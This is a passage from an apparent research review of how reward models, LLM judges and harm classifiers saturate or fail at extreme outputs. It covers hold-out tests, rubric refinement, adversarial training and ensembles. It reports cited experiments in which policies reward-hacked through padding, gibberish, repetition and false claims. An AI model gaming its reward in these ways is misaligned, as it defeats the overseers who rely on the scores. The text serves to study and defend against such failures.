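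The materials results suggest comparing two ways of training a reward model. Developers usually adjust the whole language model, and the materials method whose predictions clustered near the training range also involved adjusting the whole model. Developers could also train a version that leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the final layer, then test which version ranks the withheld answers better.

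Even so, this might not help much with answers that are good in a new way. In a separate test on unfamiliar host crystals, Sugiura and Mizoguchi's method made unusually large errors on graphite compounds. Carbon was common in the training data, but graphite's electrons behave differently from those of the other hosts. A proof that succeeds through a new idea may pose a similar problem.

### Noisy labels and hidden examples

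A hold-out test can make a good scorer look saturated if the labels are noisy. A dispute about weather forecasting shows how. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on about 249,000 local heat, cold and wind records from 2020. The more a record exceeded the previous one, the more the forecasts underestimated it, as if the models had a soft cap near the most extreme training value.

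Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that such models learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. When a record occurs, the outcome is usually more extreme than that average, so even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low. Wessel and colleagues instead tested AI models that forecast a range of outcomes, using thresholds fixed in advance. At a lead time of three days, about 97% as many heat records occurred in 2022 as WeatherNext 2, one of these models, predicted.

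The studies tested different models, so the second study doesn't prove that the models in the first had no cap. Zhang and colleagues had also anticipated the selection problem. When they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, the physics-based model still did better.

The same effect can occur with human ratings. If they contain as much random error as the noisy proxy scores that Gao and colleagues considered, each extra rating point reflects only half a point of true quality, so a perfect scorer would have a slope of 0.5 against the ratings. The noise would lower the comparison group's slope equally, so only a further drop in the top group's slope suggests compression or saturation. Developers can also select the top answers with one set of ratings and measure their quality with another.

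The opposite mistake is to credit a scorer with extrapolating when it has learned from similar extremes elsewhere. In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain on Dubai in 12 hours. The local maximum in the training data of several AI weather models was 33 millimetres, yet one of them, GraphCast, predicted more than 50 five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the training data contained similar storms in other regions with as much rain or more. They call learning from such cases *translocation*.

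Some of the same researchers had trained a weather model on data without tropical cyclones of category 3 or above, and it could not forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast category 5 storms there. A hold-out test for a reward model should therefore exclude the best answers in every subject from the training data, since excellent history essays might teach the model to recognise excellent philosophy essays.

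Removing extreme outputs from the underlying language model's training data is much harder. A reward model may never have been trained on a grade for a famous proof, but the proof itself was probably in the training data of the language model it is built on. This can make the test too easy, because a future answer that goes beyond anything people have written would not be in that data. In Takashige and colleagues' experiment, including the withheld molecules in pretraining, without their property values, raised the rank correlation from about 0.4 to 0.5.

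### Scorers that developers cannot retrain

Many developers use an LLM judge or reward model from another company and cannot choose its training data. They can still test it on a *ladder*, a series of outputs in a known order. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) builds one by adding requirements, so that each answer meets all the requirements met by the answer below it, plus more. The judge compares each pair in both orders, which shows whether it prefers the better answer or just the one in a certain position. This assumes that meeting the extra requirements makes an answer better.

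A developer can also build a ladder by starting with an excellent output and making it progressively worse. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) damages drone photographs by increasing amounts and checks whether a judge's scores fall accordingly. A developer could do the same with an expert proof by removing one necessary step at a time. If the complete proof is better than anything in the judge's training data, the highest rungs may be too. But the judge might lower its score because it detects gaps in the text, without detecting what made the original exceptional.

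*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a tool in which one language model writes examples for each level of a rubric and another checks that they match the intended level. These examples can't test for saturation above the rubric's top level, and some labels will be wrong if the checking model can't tell the top two levels apart. Tests of harm classifiers can use BingoGuard's examples, which have expert-checked labels at four levels of severity.

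The usual statistics for ladders can miss saturation. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests language models' preferences on seven-level ladders, mainly checks that no higher level does worse than a lower one. A scorer that ranks the lower four levels correctly but gives the top three the same score would pass, and its rank correlation with the true order would still be 0.96. The paper's second check, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, is for an overall upward trend, which the lower levels could produce by themselves, so the top levels need a separate test.

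Successive generations of a model can provide a more natural series of increasingly good answers. In *IPR* (2025), a paper on choosing which model should answer a prompt, rankings of models by reward score agreed with human rankings 85% of the time. One such ranking put Claude 3.5 Sonnet above Claude 3 Opus, and Opus above Claude 3 Haiku. A developer could extend the series with models released after the scorer. This assumes that newer models give better answers to the prompts in question, and that the scorer isn't responding to changes in length or style. If the gains in score shrink, the developer needs a second measure to tell saturation from slower progress.

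The order is most certain when a computer can check the result, for example by running a program or comparing an answer with a known solution. Nobody then has to judge work beyond their own ability. However, the check usually shows only whether an answer is right, not how good it is.

### How many examples are needed?

All of these tests need enough examples at the top. Suppose a scorer ranks 60% of pairs correctly in the top group, and a developer wants an 80% chance of showing that this is better than guessing, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of pairs required is:

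n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The number of pairs needed falls to 47 if the true accuracy is 70% and rises to about 780 if it is 55%. All of them must come from the top group, because pairs from the middle of the scale provide no information about saturation higher up.

The pairs should also be independent. Twenty answers to one prompt make 190 pairs, but each answer appears in 19 of them, so one misjudged answer can affect all 19. With a separate prompt for each pair, the developer needs 388 top answers. If the top group is the best 5%, that means labelling 7,760 answers.

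Labelling errors further increase the number of pairs needed. If people identify the better answer in only 80% of the top pairs, a scorer that is right on 60% of those pairs will agree with people on 56%, and the test will need about 540 pairs instead of 194.

An accuracy close to 50% is not enough to prove saturation. If the scorer got exactly half of 194 pairs right, the 95% confidence interval would run from 43% to 57%, which would rule out an accuracy of 60% but not 55%. Similarly, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* notes that showing a judge's sensitivity is unchanged requires an equivalence test, since a small study could easily miss a real difference.

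### Beyond the best available examples

Even a large and careful hold-out can only test a scorer on answers that people can label. If a scorer trained on the bottom 90% of answers ranks the top 10% correctly, it can extrapolate over that distance. But the step from today's best answers to much better ones may be longer or depend on different qualities. Developers can repeat the test with several cut-offs to see how quickly accuracy falls with distance, though they would still have to guess how the trend continues.

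Statistics can't remove this uncertainty without further assumptions, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of methods for estimating what lies beyond the largest observations.

*Extreme value theory* makes a fairly mild assumption about the tail of a distribution. For most common distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow this formula:

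P(X > x, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale, and γ determines how quickly extreme values become rare. If γ is negative, the distribution has a maximum. If γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

Suppose 1% of an AI system's outputs have a harm above 50 on a scale with no upper limit, and σ is 10. If γ is 0.2, about 1 output in 3,200 has a harm above 100. If γ is 0, about 1 in 15,000 does, and if γ is −0.2, none do. Statisticians estimate γ from the relatively few values above the threshold, so these forecasts can be very uncertain.

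The theory also assumes that future outputs come from the same distribution as past ones, but a new model or a new group of users could change that distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the theory to forecast how risks grow as a model answers more queries, and its authors hope that past queries will often represent future ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests and used a random 30% to forecast the worst risks among the rest. The forecasts were reliable, but paraphrases of the same request could appear in both groups, so the test did not show whether forecasts hold for a new kind of harm.

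Such forecasts depend on accurate measurements above the threshold. If a judge gives 10 out of 10 to every very harmful output, the fitted curve will tend to imply that 10 is the greatest possible harm. Extreme value theory can't detect saturation in the scores it is applied to.

Buriticá and Engelke's method for extending a trend beyond the data might help to correct compression. Its relative error is guaranteed to shrink as the method is fitted further into the tail. The guarantee covers only a limited distance, which depends on how the predictor and the noise are distributed. It also assumes that neither the predictor nor the outcome has a maximum.

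A developer could try to predict true quality from the reward model's score. If the score kept rising with quality, but too slowly, the developer could estimate how much quality each further point represents. But once the score stopped rising, no formula could use it to distinguish answers of very different quality, because they would all have the same score.

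## Do stronger or synthetic training examples extend the range?

If a scorer levels off above its training range, developers can try to extend that range upward by collecting better answers from a stronger model, or by having language models write harmful text at several levels of severity. A scorer trained on these examples may grade them well but still level off just above them. Most experiments so far have tested scorers only within the extended range.

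### Refining a rubric with stronger answers

After finding that rubrics often failed to separate strong answers, Zhang and colleagues used answers from stronger models to improve them in *Chasing the Tail*. Starting from GPT-4.1's original rubric, they repeated three steps:

1. Score a pool of answers with the current rubric and take the two with the highest scores.
2. Show both answers and the rubric to GPT-4.1, and ask it what distinguishes them.
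3. Have GPT-4.1 turn the differences into new or revised criteria.

One prompt is a medical question about a girl with eye pain, chills and double vision. Two answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same correct diagnosis and tied at 18 out of 20. Only one called for an urgent scan, so GPT-4.1 added a criterion for this. After that and other changes, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The table shows how often each rubric ranked pairs of answers correctly, and how Qwen3-8B-Base performed after training with that rubric on health questions. The strong pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the weak pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one by Qwen3-8B. HealthBench is a medical benchmark that uses rubrics written by physicians.

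| Answers used to refine the rubric | Strong pairs ranked correctly | Weak pairs ranked correctly | Win rate, health | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
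| Four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Refinement helped most on the strong pairs, and answers from the stronger Gemini model helped more than those from the weaker one. The best rubrics raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance and from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts. In longer training runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on rubrics refined with several varied pairs kept their gains for much longer.

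Ties counted as errors, so some of the extra accuracy may come from breaking them. If refinement had broken ties in 18% of the strong pairs and ranked those pairs at random, accuracy would have risen by 9 points, which is the whole gain. The better training results suggest that the new criteria did more than break ties at random.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the trained policies. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that disagreements between a rubric writer and a separate judge would not obscure the effect of the added answers. But this means a policy could raise its win rate by learning GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores on HealthBench, a more independent test, also improved.

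The experiment doesn't test answers better than those used for refinement. Qwen3-8B is a small model that probably writes weaker answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of the trained policies won even half of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B. The method could also miss the best answer in its own pool. If no criterion covers what makes that answer best, it may never score in the top two, and then it won't be passed to GPT-4.1.

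### Stronger answers for a reward model

Zhang and colleagues also tried training a Bradley–Terry reward model on stronger answers. For each of 5,000 health prompts, they collected a pair of answers from the starting policy and a pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 chose the better answer in each pair.

| Reward model's training data | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
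| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Adding Gemini's answers raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features that make an LLM judge more likely to choose an answer.

The reward model trained on Gemini's answers alone may also have done poorly because it learned from excellent answers and then had to grade much weaker ones, below its training range. Stronger examples may therefore need to supplement ordinary ones instead of replacing them. The test also can't show whether Gemini's answers made the reward model better at ranking excellent answers, because the policy probably wrote very few of them.

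The amount of data may also matter. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have successfully trained Bradley–Terry models on answers from other models, using up to 20 million samples. They add that specialised fields such as healthcare rarely have that much data.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Refined rubrics can still be over-optimised. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, using existing automatically generated rubrics. During training, the open model GPT-OSS-120B checked each answer against the rubric criteria. Afterwards, three stronger models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

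With the rubrics, the three judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The average answer almost tripled in length, and the number of false claims grew.

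The rubric scores had not saturated, since they were far from their maximum, but they rose for the wrong reasons. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational, because they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. The problem was worse with a weaker checking model. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

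Refining rubrics with excellent answers could worsen the imbalance, because such answers contain few errors to penalise. In the example of the girl with eye pain, two of the three extra criteria reward mentioning something, while the third penalises a wrong diagnosis. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of health rubrics, 56.5% of the refinements that introduced penalties came from pairs of answers by the weaker Gemini model, and 43.5% from pairs by the stronger one.

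Zhang and colleagues' results give a partial answer. GPT-4.1 compared whole answers without a rubric and still preferred the policies trained on refined rubrics. However, those policies had a lot of room to improve because they started from a base model that rarely beat Qwen3-8B, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues started from a model that could already follow instructions.

The gains on HealthBench are also weaker evidence than they appear. About 76% of HealthBench's weight is on criteria that reward answers for including something. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while the judges' overall rating of its answers to the same questions fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The fall is small and partly reflects the judges' instructions to count false claims and mark down padding, but it means that a higher HealthBench score does not guarantee better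 answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to criteria about errors, writing criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubrics as the policy changes.

### Training on a reward model's mistakes

Developers can also search for bad answers that a reward model scores too high, then train the model to score them lower. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find such answers. The policy earned a high reward for answers that the target reward model scored above the average ordinary answer but a second reward model scored very low.

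The method worked on three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges rated these answers worse than ordinary ones in 79% to 100% of the cases they checked.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to a reward model's training data, in which an ordinary answer was preferred to an adversarial one. They trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. The procedure took three times as much computing as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the adversarial answers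 were too similar to one another.

The best quality the policy reached rose only slightly. This makes sense, because every added pair lowers the score of a strange answer and none includes an answer better than those already in the reward model's training data. The method could even penalise real advances. If the target reward model correctly gave a brilliant answer a high score but the second reward model gave it a low one, that answer would enter the training data as a rejected one. This was unlikely in these experiments, since the policy used to search for bad answers had only 8 billion parameters.

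A more recent experiment found less benefit from retraining. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy to write replies for a mental health counselling service. They listed the habits the policy used to raise its reward, such as asking several questions at once. They then built about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of these habits and the rejected reply had at least one, and added them to the reward model's original set of roughly 30,000 examples. The retrained reward model's accuracy on an ordinary test was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before. When they trained a policy on it, the reward again kept rising after the replies had started getting worse, and most of the bad habits were new.

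The two findings are compatible. Bukharin and colleagues delayed over-optimisation but did not rule out its return, and their failed attacks all used the same search method. They also searched again after retraining, whereas Baldo and colleagues retrained once on a fixed list of habits.

Baldo and colleagues' own solution leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model checks 32 of the policy's answers for recurring flaws that seem to raise the reward model's score, and it can add one penalty to a list. A second model checks every answer against the list, and each penalty that applies lowers the answer's reward by 0.5.

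In creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of ordinary training, whatever the prompt. The penalties raised the final benchmark score from 54.8 to 60.5 and the best score during training from 58.9 to 62.1, so they improved the policy somewhat as well as reducing its later decline. But the method can penalise a habit only after it appears, and it cannot raise the score of an excellent answer that the reward model underrates.

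### Synthetic examples of severe harm

Harm classifiers test synthetic extremes more directly, because developers can request text at a particular level of severity. For BingoGuard, Yin and colleagues had language models write responses to fit their severity scale. People checked an initial set, but most training responses were labeled with their intended level. Of the 54,897 training examples, 2,600 were used to train the guard to assign severity levels.

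The resulting guard had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores across the levels) of 78.4 for severity, while GPT-4o, given five examples, had 54.3. At level 4, the most severe, the guard's F1 was 80.9 and GPT-4o's was 64.5. A guard trained only to assign severity levels had a macro-F1 of 69.3, so learning to label texts safe or unsafe as well seems to have helped.

The comparison favours BingoGuard because its test responses came from the same checked set as the examples used to generate its training data. The scale also ends at level 4, so a response far worse than anything in that level would still get a 4.

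A scale with more points doesn't remove this limit. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, trained a guard to give a severity score from 0 to 100. They used existing texts, which a language model scored with a rubric of five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Before training, they adjusted each score to fit the text's original label:

- safe text: new score = 0.4 × old score
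- unsafe text: new score = 40 + 0.6 × old score

The adjustment made the scores agree more often with human ratings, but it also shrinks the score differences between unsafe texts. For example, scores of 85 and 95 become 91 and 97.

Ding and colleagues tested the guard with three cut-offs, which treated everything above benign, above low, or above moderate as unsafe. They chose the best threshold for each competing guard at each cut-off. The table shows F1 scores for prompts.

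| Guard | Above benign | Above low | Above moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |

FlexGuard's advantage is largest at the two higher cut-offs, so its scores seem to contain more information about severity. Some of this advantage may come from using the same rubrics for its training data and the test. The guards' test scores fall partly because half of the prompts count as unsafe at the lowest cut-off but only a quarter do at the highest. Llama Guard 3's test score of 66.7 at the lowest cut-off is what a guard would get by flagging every prompt.

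None of the cut-offs separates the high tier from the extreme tier, so a guard that gave every text in both tiers a score of 100 could still do perfectly well at the highest cut-off. Ding and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between people's severity ratings and the scores from the language model that labelled the training data. But this correlation covers all five tiers, and the lower ones could account for most of it.

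### Where the new ceiling would be

These examples suggest the general objection that synthetic extremes only move the ceiling to the limit of what their creators can produce or imagine. This is true of a fixed rubric, because an answer that meets every criterion gets full marks and any strength the rubric omits earns nothing.

Stronger examples are less certain to help a reward model, whose score has no fixed maximum. In the robot experiments, networks correctly ranked performances that were better than any they had trained on. New examples near the top of the quality range could still help by showing which qualities matter once an answer has no obvious faults. Separately learned features may also extend the range, since they helped a simple regressor in materials science predict beyond its training range.

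Generating many answers with a model and keeping the best can also raise the limit on how good the training examples are. Suppose the quality of the model's answers is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of 16 answers would then average about 13.5, and the best of 1,000 about 16.5. But someone has to identify the best answer, and using a scorer that saturates at 12 would mean choosing at random among the answers above 12.

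Using answers from a stronger model works only if a stronger model exists. Zhang and colleagues improved the training of an 8-billion-parameter policy with answers from some of the most capable models available at the time. A company training the world's most capable model can't do this, although it may need the extended range more than anyone else.

A harm severity scale can include levels for which no example exists, because someone can describe an attack that kills a million people without knowing how to carry it out. But the classifier would still have to recognise the text that makes such an attack possible. Developers have good reason not to write that text, and a classifier trained on descriptions of disasters might not recognise technical instructions.

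A hold-out test could show whether new examples help with outputs more extreme than the examples themselves. Researchers could train one guard on texts up to moderate severity and another on texts up to high severity, then compare how well each ranks high-severity texts against extreme ones. They could also refine rubrics on answers from a middling model and test them on pairs of answers from the best one. If the added examples improve the ranking only at their own level, developers will need new ones each time AI systems produce something more extreme.

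## Does disagreement among several scorers expose extreme outputs?

Developers can add stronger examples only if they know that outputs have left the training range. A saturated score doesn't show this, because it looks like any other high score, but disagreement between scorers might. If the scorers in an *ensemble* (a group of separately trained scorers used together) agree on familiar answers but not on a new one, the new answer may lie outside their training range.

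Disagreement among scorers rises in some experiments when a policy exploits reward model errors. But scorers often make the same errors, and a ceiling on their scores can keep those scores close together when uncertainty should be highest.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Developers usually combine the scores R₁ to R_k from k reward models in one of three ways:

mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

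penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. A single model that badly overrates an answer raises the mean but not the minimum.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules using Gao and colleagues' design, with a large gold model and smaller proxies. In some runs they reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

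Under best-of-N, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles raised the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Over-optimisation did not appear with the minimum or the penalised mean, but it did with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01) stopped it without notably lowering the final gold score. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to stop it, which clearly lowered the score.

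Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the proxies' scores during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the plain mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalised mean. Disagreement therefore rose as the policy found answers that some proxies overrated. Like other over-optimisation experiments, this one doesn't show how the proxies would score answers that were actually better.

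### Errors that every member shares

*Helping or Herding?* reports a less encouraging experiment, mostly with human preference data. Its researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model read. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of these choices may have been near-ties, but reward models with similar accuracy on a standard test can still disagree about which answer is best.

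Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models gave these win rates over the starting policy, according to a bigger reward model:

| Scorer | Win rate under best-of-64 |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, average | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

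Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared weaknesses. When a policy was trained on one of these ensembles to be a helpful assistant, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The members generally rewarded the same habits, so their disagreement did little to prevent them.

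The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the *decision boundary*, where two answers get nearly equal scores, but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, people preferred slightly longer summaries in the Reddit data. Every reward model could learn this preference and extend it to lengths beyond any in the training data, so all would give a very long summary a very high score. Reverting to a constant could also produce false agreement, because models trained on the same labels would revert to similar values.

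*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found that disagreement is a weak guide to error. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to choose which pairs of summaries people should label. At each step, they drew 16 pairs at random and chose the one on which the models disagreed most. After 4,096 choices, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

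To check whether the method failed because all the pairs were about equally informative, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of another reward model, whose exact probabilities they knew. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, so the ensemble was often wrong even when its members agreed. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Pretraining several models would help, but it takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model several times.

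### Agreement at the ceiling

A hard cap causes a further problem. Imagine that five LLM judges grade two answers out of 10:

| Answer | Grades | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6, 7, 8, 6, 7 | 6.8 | 0.56 |
| Far beyond the scale | 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10, 10 | 9.92 | 0.0056 |

The variance is 100 times smaller for the second answer, so the judges look much more certain about it. On a scale without a cap, they might have disagreed widely about how good it was. The cap forces some of this agreement, because grades from 0 to 10 with a mean of m can't have a variance above m(10 − m), which is 21.8 for the first answer and 0.8 for the second. A developer who sends only the highest-variance answers to human reviewers would therefore tend to miss the answers at the cap.

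For harm classifiers, comparing logits instead of probabilities avoids the cap at 1. If five guards give a text logits of 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10, their probabilities of harm all lie between 0.982 and 0.99995. The standard deviation is 0.007 for the probabilities and 2.3 for the logits, so the disagreement is visible only in the logits. It is still hard to interpret, because all five guards rate the text as almost certainly unsafe, and one may give higher logits only because it trained for longer. If the developer uses the maximum or minimum score, switching to logits makes no difference, because the sigmoid keeps the scores in the same order.

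Reward model scores have no cap, but their zero points can differ, so two models could rank answers identically and still score the same answer 20 points apart. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward model uncertainty, describes centring the scores around zero as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. The centring happens during training, so the zero points could still diverge on unfamiliar prompts. To avoid this problem, one can take the difference between each model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, and compare those differences across models.

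Disagreement can expose extreme outputs well if the models have no cap and level off at different points. The next table uses five hypothetical reward models that are accurate up to 8, 9, 11, 13 and 15 and flat above those points. The last column uses λ = 0.5, the value that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-N.

| True quality | Scores | Variance | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
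| 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 8, 9, 11, 12, 12 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 8 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 8, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 8 | 7.9 |

Here the variance correctly flags both extreme answers. But taking the minimum gives all three answers the same score, and the penalised mean ranks the best answer last. Rules that protect a policy from overestimation can therefore create saturation or reverse the ranking. A developer who wants to find real advances should use disagreement to choose answers for human review, but not subtract it from the reward.

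### What disagreement can and can't measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how disagreement relates to error. They treat each judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a constant for the prompt, and an error that varies between answers. Their formulas for J judges assume that the scores are on a common scale, the constants are the same for all judges, and every judge's error has the same variance σ². If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then:

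variance of the mean score's error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The two quantities always add up to σ², so when one rises, the other falls. With five judges and σ² = 1, they take these values:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number of independent judges |
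|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between judges. Averaging the scores cancels most of that part but leaves the error the judges share. So if the judges' errors stay the same size but become more alike, the judges agree more and their average becomes less reliable.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can work out the shared error from the scores alone. If five judges all give an answer 8, its true quality might be 8, 12 (if every judge is 4 points too low) or 3 (if every judge is 5 points too high). The scores are the same in all three cases, so no statistic calculated from them can tell the cases apart. Judges that saturate at the same point share an error of this kind.

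The shared error matters more as a developer searches through more answers. Suppose the errors are no more prone to extreme values than a normal distribution with variance v. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of K answers, the ensemble overrates it by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from the constant for the prompt. For 1,000 answers, this limit is 1.7 points with uncorrelated errors and 3.6 points with a correlation of 0.9. The limit applies to answers drawn from a fixed distribution and to some searches that adapt to earlier scores. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, because the policy may move to answers on which the errors behave differently.

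A developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks answers, to find the shared error. A second learned judge is a poor substitute because its own mistakes look like an error shared by all the others. In one experiment, Afrin and Shihab measured errors against a separate reward model and found that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may therefore be higher.

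Another of their experiments used school math problems with known answers. Choosing answers by the average score of five judges, rather than by a typical single judge, raised the share of problems answered correctly by 2.8 percentage points. Neither using the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so the judges were mostly scoring wrong answers.

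### Measuring distance from the training data

Instead of asking whether several scorers agree, a developer can measure how far an output lies from the training data. A common choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the model's representation of the new text, μ is the average representation of the training texts, and Σ describes how much those representations vary in each direction and how the variations are related. A shift of 1 counts as 0.5 in a direction where the training representations have a standard deviation of 2, but as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.1. The distance doesn't depend on the score, so it can still increase when the score is capped at 10. Computing it requires the training data, or at least μ and Σ. LeVine and colleagues used the reward model's output scores instead, partly because developers don't always release this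 data.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the idea to harm classifiers. The guard measures how far a prompt is from the average safe and the average unsafe training text, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if both distances exceed a threshold.

One method in *RewardUQ* calculates the uncertainty of a reward model's score as √(hᵀ A⁻¹ h), where h is the language model's representation of the answer and the matrix A adds up the differences between the two answers in each training pair. The uncertainty is large when h points in a direction in which the training pairs rarely differed. If the pairs differed in their number of errors but hardly ever in originality, a highly original answer would get an uncertain score, provided that the language model represents originality. This method ranked above the ensembles in most comparisons, but no method was consistently best. The tests used ordinary preference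 benchmarks, so they don't show whether the uncertainty rises for exceptional answers.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to keep only the information in a response that helps to predict people's preferences. They then used distance in the resulting representation to detect over-optimisation. Answers that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting policy's answers, while the trained policy's normal answers stayed close. This held for four language models and 15 datasets.

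Miao and colleagues then trained with a penalty on answers far from the starting policy's, which reduced over-optimisation. The penalty did not measure distance from the reward model's training data, so, like Dai and colleagues' method, it could discourage real improvements.

### A direct comparison on harm classifiers

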